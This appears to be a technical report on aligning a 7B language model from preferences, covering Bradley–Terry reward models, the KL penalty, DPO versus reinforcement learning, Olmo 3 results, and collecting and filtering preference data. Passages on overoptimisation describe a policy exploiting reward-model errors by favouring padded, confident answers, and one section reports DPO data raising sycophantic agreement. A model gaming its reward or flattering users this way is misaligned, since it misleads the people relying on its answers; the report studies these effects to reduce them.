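# Aligning a 7B Language Model from Human Preferences: Reward Models, KL Budgets, Data and Compute

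## How preference alignment works and what must be decided

Preference alignment is the part of a language model's training that uses judgements, made by people or another AI system, about which of two responses to a prompt is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI established as a recipe with InstructGPT in 2022 and later credited for much of ChatGPT's success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out three stages: fine-tune a model until it can follow instructions, train a second model to score responses as people would, then adjust the first model so that its responses score higher. This report concerns a model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), a size for which complete open recipes exist.

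A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. After pretraining on a large body of text, the model only continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses teaches it to answer questions, and preference training starts from the resulting weights, called the SFT checkpoint. Preference training updates one copy of this checkpoint, the policy, and keeps a second copy frozen as the reference model, which is used to measure how far the policy has drifted. The policy is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

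### Why compare responses instead of writing more of them

An alternative to collecting preferences is more SFT, but people have to write the examples. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the usual argument that people find it hard to describe what they value and harder still to write text that embodies it, while ranking a few finished outputs is easier. Someone who could not draft a good summary of a lease can still notice that one summary leaves out the notice period. Annotators can also judge responses that are better than any they could write, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives this as part of the explanation for the gains Meta reported with its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators for those models wrote a prompt, then chose between two responses from different model variants. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million such choices.

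Comparisons can also carry information that good examples lack. The clearest evidence at 7B comes from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The experiment used a development SFT checkpoint that averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. Fine-tuning it further on responses from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. Training on preference pairs, with responses from the same source as the preferred half and responses from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected half, raised the average to 72.9. This shows that responses can be useless as examples to imitate but still useful as the preferred half of a pair. No human judged those pairs, so the experiment has no bearing on how easy judging is for people.

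### From choices to scores

A preference pair records only that one response (the chosen one) beat another (the rejected one). To train against preferences in general, one needs a number for any response, including responses nobody has compared. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

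Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response's chance rises to 73% with a reward gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the rater perceives each response's true reward plus some random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of picking a response is the logistic function $\sigma$ applied to its reward minus the other's.

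A reward model is a network, usually another copy of the SFT checkpoint with a single-number output, that fits $r$ to the pairs. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(\text{chosen} - \text{rejected})$. A pair contributes 0.31 to this loss if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The scale does matter, because doubling all the rewards requires doubling any setting that trades reward against something else. This is one reason to be wary of copying such settings from another project.

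The Bradley–Terry model's weak point is that it treats all raters as one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges in a footnote that Bradley–Terry is not a reasonable assumption when a dataset pools many raters, as any large dataset must, but still uses it, as does nearly all other work. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the short answer and 40% always prefer the long one. The best-fitting reward gap is 0.41 in favour of the short answer, which represents a mild preference that none of the raters holds.

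The proxy reward is the fitted reward model's score, which stands in for the gold reward. The gold reward is the true preference or, in experiments, the score of a much stronger model used in its place.

### The objective and its exact solution

Maximising the proxy reward alone turns out to be a bad idea. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

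Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

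Unusually for deep learning, this problem has an exact answer:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this in two lines by rewriting the objective as $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Physicists know this as the Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had policies of the same form by the mid-2000s. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this history and remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered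 the form. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives a Bayesian interpretation in which the reference model is the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ acts as the likelihood.

To see what $\beta$ does, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is correct but curt, B is correct and complete, and C is long, confident and padded. The reward model gives them proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Careful raters would put C no higher than A, so the gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.

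| | A | B | C | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Solution at β = 1 | 31% | 50% | 19% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Solution at β = 0.25 | 0.4% | 11% | 88% | 1.88 | 0.11 | 2.39 |

For β = 1, the three weights are 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, 0.35 × 2.72 = 0.95 and 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.37. Dividing them by their sum, 1.92, gives the second row. At β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large, so C's reference probability is multiplied by nearly 3,000 and C gets most of the probability. A policy that always answered C would earn a reward of 2 but have a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the reference. At β = 1, its reward minus the KL penalty would be −1.0, compared with 0.65 for the optimal policy.

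We know the formula for $\pi^*$, but we still have to train because the formula includes $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ responses of 200 tokens, too many to list. Every training algorithm for this objective approaches $\pi^*$ without computing $Z(x)$.

### What the penalty is for

The reward model is trained on labelled pairs of responses, mostly from the SFT checkpoint or similar models. Labels support its rankings of similar responses, but it extrapolates when responses are very different. Optimisation steers the policy towards whatever scores highest, even when the score is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, without the KL penalty, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

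In the table's small example, the proxy reward more than doubles between β = 1 and β = 0.25, while the gold reward falls below its starting value. This is known as overoptimisation. The example is mild because if annotators had compared random pairs from the reference model, about one pair in ten would have included C, which would probably have been enough to correct its score. A real exploit may be so rare in the reference model's output that no annotator ever saw one.

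The penalty is still a crude tool because it doesn't use the gold reward. It suppresses a rare response that is excellent as strongly as an equally rare one that the reward model overrates. If C had deserved its score of 2, β = 0.25 would have been the better choice. The right β therefore depends on the range over which the reward model is accurate, which has to be measured.

A team can start measuring with best-of-N, which samples N responses from a fixed model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In the example, best-of-N picks C whenever it appears in the sample. With N = 4, it picks C 19% of the time and B 68% of the time, and the gold reward is 0.68, better than either trained policy in the table. With N = 64, it picks C 96% of the time and the gold reward falls to 0.04. Best-of-N changes no weights, so a team can see a reward model fail this way before committing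 to a training run.

Whether best-of-N predicts what training will do is a fair worry. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared it with the exact solution, approximated by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model and reweighting them exponentially. Gold reward followed the same law under both methods, growing with the square root of the logarithm of the comparison budget. That is encouraging, though the reweighting is an idealised optimiser and a real training run may stop somewhere else. (That paper writes β for the inverse of the β used here, so its large values mean a weak penalty. It pays to check.)

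### Two routes to the same optimum

One way to train the policy is with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, subject to the KL penalty. The other way is to train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The main method of this kind, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the closed-form solution to write the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, so that fitting the pairs trains the policy in one supervised stage.

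In comparisons that Swamy and colleagues cite from academic, industrial and open-source groups, the two-stage route repeatedly outperforms the direct one. Yet they prove that both routes reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and the optimisation is exact. They also argue that a reward model can only lose information contained in the preference pairs and that sampling from the policy adds none, which seems to favour the direct route.

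The paper tests several explanations for this gap by training Pythia models to summarise posts. Both kinds of model started from the same checkpoint and used the same data, with DPO as the optimiser throughout so that differences between algorithms could not affect the result. Better regularisation, on-policy sampling and the wider range of data open to a reward model each failed to explain the gap alone. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is that checking a response is simpler than generating one. A reward model then has an easier function to learn from a limited set of pairs, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple checker. The paper presents this explanation tentatively, which seems about right given that it tested one task on one older model family. If the hypothesis holds, a reward model is probably worth training where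 good responses are much easier to recognise than to produce.

### Where preference training sits in an open 7B recipe

By 2026 preference training is usually one stage among several. Lambert divides post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, into SFT, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right. Olmo 3 runs them in that order at 7B: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Its Instruct model, the version that answers without a long reasoning trace, used about 2.15 million prompts for SFT, 260,000 for DPO and 172,000 for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores after each stage, averaged over three runs:

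| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| IFEval (obeying checkable instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, win rate with a model as judge) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

DPO nearly doubled the chat score and supplied most of the gain in mathematics, so it improved more than style. Reinforcement learning then raised mathematics and instruction-following scores further, but it lowered chat and safety scores somewhat and left factual recall below its SFT level.

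The DPO stage appears to be useful even when reinforcement learning follows. On the reasoning version of the 7B model, SFT alone averaged 70.1 over ten benchmarks. Adding reinforcement learning gave 71.9, adding DPO gave 72.7, and adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave 74.1. These are single runs with gaps of a point or two, and the comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning followed by DPO, so the evidence for keeping DPO is stronger than the evidence for putting it first.

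Unlike the textbook pipeline, Olmo 3 has no reward model fitted to preference pairs. In the reinforcement learning stage, programs check mathematics, code and instruction-following, and a general-purpose language model grades responses to the chat prompts, which make up about 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts. The team also dropped the KL penalty in this stage and saw no resulting instability or overoptimisation. This is probably largely because a program that compares an answer with the known solution stays accurate however far the policy drifts. Dropping the penalty would be rash with a learned reward model. Even with checkable rewards, training on instruction-following alone lowered chat quality, and the team needed a mixture of tasks to maintain it.

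### The decisions, in order

A team starting from a 7B SFT checkpoint has to settle the following, roughly in this sequence. Early choices constrain later ones.

1. What "better" means for this model, and who judges it: paid annotators, a stronger language model, or a rule such as Olmo 3's pairing of a large model's response with a small one's.
2. Which responses to compare and how many pairs to collect. Pairs sampled from the team's own checkpoint tell a reward model about the region where the policy will start. Pairs from other models are easier to come by.
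3. Whether to train a reward model at all. If so, the team must choose its size and starting weights, then test it on held-out pairs and with best-of-N before any policy trains against it.
4. The training algorithm. With a reward model the main candidates are PPO, RLOO and GRPO, three reinforcement learning methods that differ mostly in how they judge whether a response did better than expected. Without one, the candidates are DPO and its variants.
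5. How far the policy may move from the reference model (the KL budget), and the β that should keep it there.
6. How to divide the available GPU time between generating responses, training, and repeat runs at other settings. Olmo 3's developers swept learning rate and dataset size for DPO, because more pairs eventually made some benchmarks worse.
7. What to measure during the run, and which readings will end it. A rising proxy reward cannot be the only one, since it rises in the good runs and the bad ones alike.

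## Collecting preference data: sources, quality and amount

A preference pair needs a prompt, two responses and a judgement, and a team can source each separately. NVIDIA's set of 40,476 human-labelled pairs, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is a useful running example because NVIDIA documented nearly every choice it made. Such documentation is rare, and Lambert, in the *Preference Data* chapter of his RLHF book, counts the collection of human preferences among the most opaque parts of the pipeline.

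### Prompts and responses

NVIDIA's prompts come from logs of real chatbot use. WildChat, a log of a million conversations ending in April 2024, supplied the general and scientific prompts. ShareGPT, about 90,000 conversations that users volunteered up to April 2023, supplied the code and multilingual prompts.

Prompts have to be hard enough that two responses differ in quality. Labels on the multilingual subset cluster around a tie, while those on the other subsets cluster around a clear preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that people sent easy multilingual requests to the weaker chatbots of early 2023, so two newer models both answer them well. They also note that a different vendor supplied the annotators for the other subsets and may have trained them to give stronger judgements. The data can't show which explanation is right. One precaution that takes little compute is to have the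 SFT checkpoint answer each candidate prompt a few times and drop the prompts whose answers barely differ.

NVIDIA generated the responses with 17 models ranging from Gemma 2B to Nemotron 340B, using two different models for each prompt. Because the models vary so much in ability, many pairs should have an obvious winner. But the models date from August 2024 or earlier, so the responses probably don't include the typical outputs of a 7B checkpoint that a team is training today.

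### Who judges, and in what form

More than 6,400 paid annotators from 77 countries and regions judged the NVIDIA pairs. Science prompts went to people with relevant degrees and code prompts to people who had worked as software engineers. Annotators could search the web but not use a language model. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, with three steps in each direction from "slightly better" to "much better" and no option for a tie. They explained each choice in a sentence or two.

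Most training code discards the grade. Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale in its early RLHF work and then, as Lambert notes, reduced them to binary labels. A grade is still worth collecting because it lets a team drop near-ties later, although, judging by the multilingual labels, the threshold for a near-tie should probably be set separately for each vendor. Writing reasons takes annotators longer, but those reasons are the quickest way to discover that annotators are rewarding length or a confident tone.

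Users can provide preference data without pay. Some products ask for a thumbs up or down, and Arena, a public comparison site, shows visitors two models' answers side by side and lets them vote for one or declare a tie. The prompts are fresh and realistic, but voters have no guidelines and nobody else judges the same comparison. The voter also wrote the prompt, and Lambert reports a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether different people should write the prompts and judge the answers, since someone who has just stated a view may prefer the answer that agrees with it.

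An AI judge costs far less than a person. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset from 2023. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 favours responses resembling its own and that OpenAI's terms restrict commercial use of its labels. They also object that it reaches only 86.0% accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the response known to be better. That figure is weak evidence today because GPT-4 is an old model and Wang and colleagues themselves call RewardBench flawed and nearly saturated. Self-preference is a more lasting concern and a good reason to use a judge from a different model family than the one that generated the responses.

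Some preference pairs can be made without a judge. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For instruction-following, a team can prompt a model with and without a constraint, such as a word limit, then store both responses under the prompt that includes the constraint.

### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

The Olmo 3 team took another shortcut for about half of Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference set behind its Instruct model, by ranking a larger model's response above a smaller model's without a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the set into 125,000 of these pairs, which put a Qwen3 32B response above a Qwen3 0.6B response, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged among responses from 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs, for a total of 260,000. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti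 and colleagues, 2026), a study of token weighting in DPO, implies nearly the same total, since it kept about 209,000 pairs and reports that as 80% of the set.

The strong-against-weak heuristic also makes the model more sycophantic. The sycophancy study found that the rate at which Olmo 3 7B agrees with a user's stated opinion when it shouldn't more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged half of the data alone gave a lower rate than training on the strong-against-weak half alone. Nobody had chosen the strong-against-weak pairs for agreeableness, but when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the policy can lower its loss by picking up any habit that distinguishes the two.

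The gains may not carry over to other models either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested pairs that matched responses from Qwen3 4B or 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B. Benchmark averages changed by between −1.0 and +1.6 points on several models, including Mistral 7B Instruct, whereas Olmo 3's development checkpoint had gained 2.6 points from such pairs. A team should try a few thousand pairs before relying on the method.

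| Source | Size | Where the label comes from | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | Three to five paid annotators | Responses from 2024 models |
| Arena votes | Grows with traffic | One visitor per comparison | No guidelines; the prompt's author judges |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts, four responses each | GPT-4 scores on several aspects | Judge bias; conflicting aspect scores |
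| Dolci-Instruct-DPO | 260,000 pairs | Model size for half, GPT-4.1 for most of the rest | More sycophancy; uncertain transfer |

### Agreement and label noise

Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.890 for their labels. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1, and the weighting penalises a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more than a one-step difference. The value describes the labels after cleaning, which is part of why it is so high. For each pair of responses, the team kept only the three annotations closest to one another, then dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Suppose five annotators give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where positive numbers favour the second response. The closest three are 1, 2 and 3, so the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the second response, although two of the five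 annotators preferred the first.

Raw agreement is more useful for planning. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

and 73% agreement implies $p \approx 0.84$. About one label in six is then wrong, and even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of single labels. A majority vote of three annotators is right 93% of the time, and a vote of five 97%. The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard. In practice the errors concentrate on close pairs, where a mistake does less harm.

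For training, it is usually better to label more pairs once than fewer pairs three times, provided that prompts are plentiful. As a rough rule, a label that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ carries $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information as a clean one. If about 16% of judgements are wrong, 30,000 single judgements on separate pairs carry as much information as about 13,800 clean labels. Using the same number of judgements to label 10,000 pairs by majority vote of three gives the equivalent of only about 7,400. Repeated labels belong in the held-out set, where wrong labels make a good reward model look bad.

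### What the labels cost

Lambert puts a smaller vendor contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, but doesn't say how many comparisons it buys. A team therefore has to estimate the price per comparison from the work involved. The average NVIDIA pair has 2,638 characters of context and two responses of 1,695 characters each, or roughly 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read. If reading, checking facts and writing a reason take ten minutes in total, at an assumed $30 an hour including the vendor's margin, each judgement costs $5.

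For an AI judge, the same text is about 1,500 tokens. The table is based on an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens and two readings of each pair, with the responses swapped the second time to cancel any preference for the first position.

| | 10,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One human judgement per pair | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Three human judgements per pair | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
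| AI judge, both orders | $60 | $600 |

Specialists at $90 an hour would triple the human figures. Even if these estimates are off by a factor of three, human labels still cost far more than AI labels, which explains why many new teams skip human data. Teams that buy it should have the training pipeline working before the first delivery. Lambert warns that vendors book mathematics and coding experts weeks ahead, so a team can't easily postpone a batch, and that data goes stale if it doesn't fit straight into the pipeline. He also says that default contract terms often forbid releasing anything built from the data.

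### When a subset beats the full set

Several recent studies suggest that teams train on more pairs than they should. The most relevant one for a 7B model concerns the loss of earlier abilities. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference data from 2022. They compared the full set with a random 5% and a selected 5%. General ability is the average over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, code and mathematics. Preference accuracy is how often the model gives the chosen response in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one. These are the results for the helpfulness data:

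| Training pairs | Llama: general ability | Llama: preference accuracy | Qwen: general ability | Qwen: preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 61.6 | 81.5 | 62.8 |
| All 43,835 | 71.5 | 65.4 | 79.2 | 66.2 |
| Random 5% | 74.8 | 64.8 | 80.4 | 64.8 |
| Selected 5% | 76.0 | 66.3 | 81.1 | 66.2 |

On Llama, training on the full set lowered general ability by 5.4 points, while training on the selected 2,200 pairs lowered it by less than one point and gave slightly better preference accuracy. Part of the benefit comes from training less. With three passes over the data in batches of 128, the full set takes about 1,030 updates and the subset about 50, and training on a random 5% of the pairs avoids more than half of the drop. The study didn't include the obvious control of stopping the full-data run early, and nobody judged the trained models' responses.

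The evidence for the selection rule itself is better, because it comes from equal-sized groups. Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into fifths by a score and trained a model on each fifth. One score was based on the reference margin, which is the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives the chosen response minus the same average for the rejected one. Training on the fifth with margins closest to zero lowered general ability by 0.1 points, while training on the fifth with margins furthest from zero lowered it by 3.5 points and improved the model's grasp of preferences less. If the margin is large and positive, the model already prefers the chosen response and has little to learn from the pair, whereas a large negative margin means that training has to reverse a strong preference.

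Another score was the difference in length. DPO works on the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, summed over tokens. If $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are the average log-ratios per token for the chosen and rejected responses, the margin that DPO widens is

$$\bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the two averages, $\Delta\ell$ is the chosen length minus the rejected length, and $\bar\ell$ is the mean length. Take a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100. Raising the log-ratio of every token in both by 0.01 adds 2 to the margin without distinguishing the responses at all. The most lopsided fifth cost 2.2 points of general ability, against 0.4 for the most even.

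Noisy labels are another reason to filter. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples have conflicting preferences, where a response wins on one aspect, such as honesty, but loses overall. They trained a small reward model for each aspect and kept the 30% of pairs on which the aspects agreed most. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.0% with the full set to 26.1% with the selected pairs. Total compute, including selection, fell from 33.6 to 18.6 GPU-hours. A random 30% scored 19.6%, so adding the other 70% of the data made almost no difference. Relabelling every pair by its average aspect score, with no filtering, reached 22.2% and needs no further annotation if a team already has aspect scores.

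Whether a pair is useful also depends on the model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the policy briefly, then trained a second copy on a validation set. They scored each pair by how much the second copy reduced the pair's loss and by how strongly the policy already favoured the chosen response, and kept pairs in the middle range of both scores. The lowest-scoring pairs tended to be mislabelled or ambiguous, and the highest-scoring led to overfitting.

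Keeping 64% of UltraFeedback this way raised Llama-3.1-8B's AlpacaEval win rate against its own SFT checkpoint from 78.4% to 87.1%, and Qwen3-8B's from 63.9% to 71.5%. Filtering by GPT-4's scores helped Llama but gave Qwen no improvement over training on the full set. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its scores draw on a validation set containing a fifth of the data. Still, a filtered dataset that helped one model may not help another.

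These subsets did better on older or AI-labelled data, in studies that trained policies directly on the pairs, so the results don't show that a reward model needs fewer pairs. A team can test this on its own data by training on a random half of the pairs. If the result matches training on the full set, money is better spent on harder prompts or cleaner labels than on more pairs of the same kind.

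### How many pairs recipes use

| Recipe | Year | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 33,000 prompts with 4 to 9 ranked responses each |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | More than 1 million human comparisons |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 2025 | 260,000 pairs, no human labels on the main subsets |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 8B models | 2025 | 64% of UltraFeedback |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 30% of UltraFeedback |
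| Dutulescu and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B | 2026 | About 209,000 pairs |
| Kim and colleagues, 7B and 8B models | 2026 | About 2,200 pairs per objective |

InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so they produced roughly 200,000 pairs or more. But pairs that share a prompt provide much of the same information, so the number of prompts is a fairer measure for comparing dataset sizes.

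The largest number of preference pairs is more than 400 times the smallest, but the number of pairs predicts results poorly. Ettinger and colleagues saw the MATH score of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B rise by 14.5 points during DPO. Dutulescu and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint and used 80% of the same pairs, but standard DPO raised MATH by only 1.0 point. A shortage of pairs did not cause this gap. Dutulescu and colleagues had dropped multi-turn pairs and those with more than 2,048 tokens of text, and their training settings may account for the rest of the difference.

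A reasonable plan for a 7B model is to start with 10,000 to 20,000 preference pairs, then keep doubling that number only while held-out results improve. How much the attainable reward grows with more pairs depends on the KL budget.

### When on-policy responses are worth their cost

Strictly, on-policy data consists of responses sampled from the current policy. Lambert uses the term more loosely for responses from the current family of models. He calls such data particularly important for RLHF but acknowledges that the need is not well documented. One reason to use it is that a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training pairs. Another is that when DPO uses pairs from other models, much of the training signal concerns wording that the policy would rarely produce.

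Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested RS-DPO, a baseline that builds its preference pairs from the SFT checkpoint's own responses, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It beat training on all of UltraFeedback in seven of eight comparisons. On AlpacaEval, its win rate was 84.8% compared with 78.4% for Llama, and 74.1% compared with 63.9% for Qwen. But training on their filtered subset of UltraFeedback, which is entirely off-policy, beat RS-DPO in six of the eight comparisons, so careful selection seems able to make up for much of the mismatch between off-policy data and the model being trained.

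Sampling responses takes little time. Two responses of NVIDIA's average length to each of 10,000 prompts come to about 8.5 million tokens. At the roughly 2,900 tokens per second that Ettinger and colleagues measured with one eight-GPU node generating, that would take about 50 minutes. Labelling is the main expense, because the labels become outdated as the policy changes. If a program or an AI judge supplies the labels, on-policy pairs should be the default. If people supply them, on-policy pairs are best used to train a reward model that the policy will train against, with a new batch collected once the policy has drifted. Meta collected Llama 2's comparisons in 14 such batches.

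On-policy sampling is limited by what the checkpoint can already do. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight samples have only a 15% chance of including a correct solution, and most pairs would compare two wrong answers. Responses from a stronger model are useful for such problems.

### A procedure for collecting the pairs

1. Run a pilot of 500 pairs with three judgements each, and have team members label 50 of them too. Five hundred pairs measure agreement to within about two percentage points (one standard error). Expect to throw much of this batch away.
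2. Compute raw agreement before any cleaning. At 65%, nearly one label in four is wrong under the formula above, and the guidelines probably need rewriting. Check also that the first response wins about half the time. An AI judge should go through the same pilot against the human labels.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, then remove any prompt that shares a long run of words, say ten, with a benchmark the team will report. People paste test questions into chatbots, so public logs contain them.
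4. Compare lengths. If the chosen response is longer in 6,500 of 10,000 pairs, a rule that always picks the longer one scores 65%, and a reward model can learn that rule. Dropping 3,000 of those pairs at random restores balance. The Olmo 3 team instead limited the length difference to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn pairs.
5. Hold out about 10% of the prompts, along with every pair and every conversation turn that belongs to them. Splitting by pair instead would leak: when one prompt has six pairs, a held-out pair almost certainly has a sibling in the training set.

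## Building the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. A language model's final layer turns the internal vector at each position into one number for every vocabulary entry. A reward model replaces this layer with a head that turns the vector into a single number. If the vectors hold 4,096 numbers, as is common in 7B models, the head adds about 4,096 weights, which are usually trained together with the rest of the network.

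To score a response, the code joins it to its prompt in the policy's chat format, runs the network once and applies the head at the last token. Each position in these models carries information only about the text up to that point, so only the last position reflects the whole response. In a batch, the code pads short responses to a common length, so the last position may be padding. Lambert gives sample code that uses the padding mask to find the last real token. A quick test is to score a response alone and then in a batch with longer ones. If the two scores differ by more than rounding error, the code is probably reading a padding position.

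### The loss on two pairs

Training minimises the loss introduced earlier, $-\log \sigma(\text{chosen} - \text{rejected})$, known as the pairwise logistic loss. Suppose the model ranks one pair correctly and another wrongly:

| | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | Probability given to the label | Loss | Pressure to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked correctly | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
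| Ranked wrongly | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 31% | 1.17 | 0.69 |

How strongly each pair affects the weights depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap. The size of that slope is one minus the probability the model gives to the label, so it is three times as large for the wrongly ranked pair. The average loss is 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.69 a model would get by giving every response the same score.

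Noisy labels limit how low the held-out loss can go. If each label is right 84% of the time, as InstructGPT's agreement rate implies, and every pair is equally hard, the ideal reward gap between the better and worse responses is 1.66 and the lowest possible loss is 0.44. A training loss far below that suggests the model is memorising labels.

Shuffling pairs that share a prompt through the dataset can make a reward model overfit, as it did with InstructGPT's. According to Lambert, the fix was to put all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and average their losses, so that prompts with more responses didn't dominate.

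### Which model to start from

The main candidates for the reward model's starting point are the policy's own SFT checkpoint and a stronger instruction-tuned model from another developer. Accuracy tests favour the stronger model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a benchmark and trained 120 reward models in a common setup. The best one built on the SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3 8B, an open model derived from Llama 3.1, scored 68.2 on the benchmark. The best ones built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 72.8 and 73.3.

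*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) compared 40 chat models of up to about 10B parameters. Within each size group, the best backbone beat the usual choice, Llama 3, by 3% to 14%. Starting from an SFT model instead of a pretrained one raised the score by 15.5%, while later alignment stages lowered it by 3% to 5%. *RewardBench 2* found almost no difference between Tulu's SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints, so the drop from later stages may be specific to the older benchmark that Ahrabian and colleagues used.

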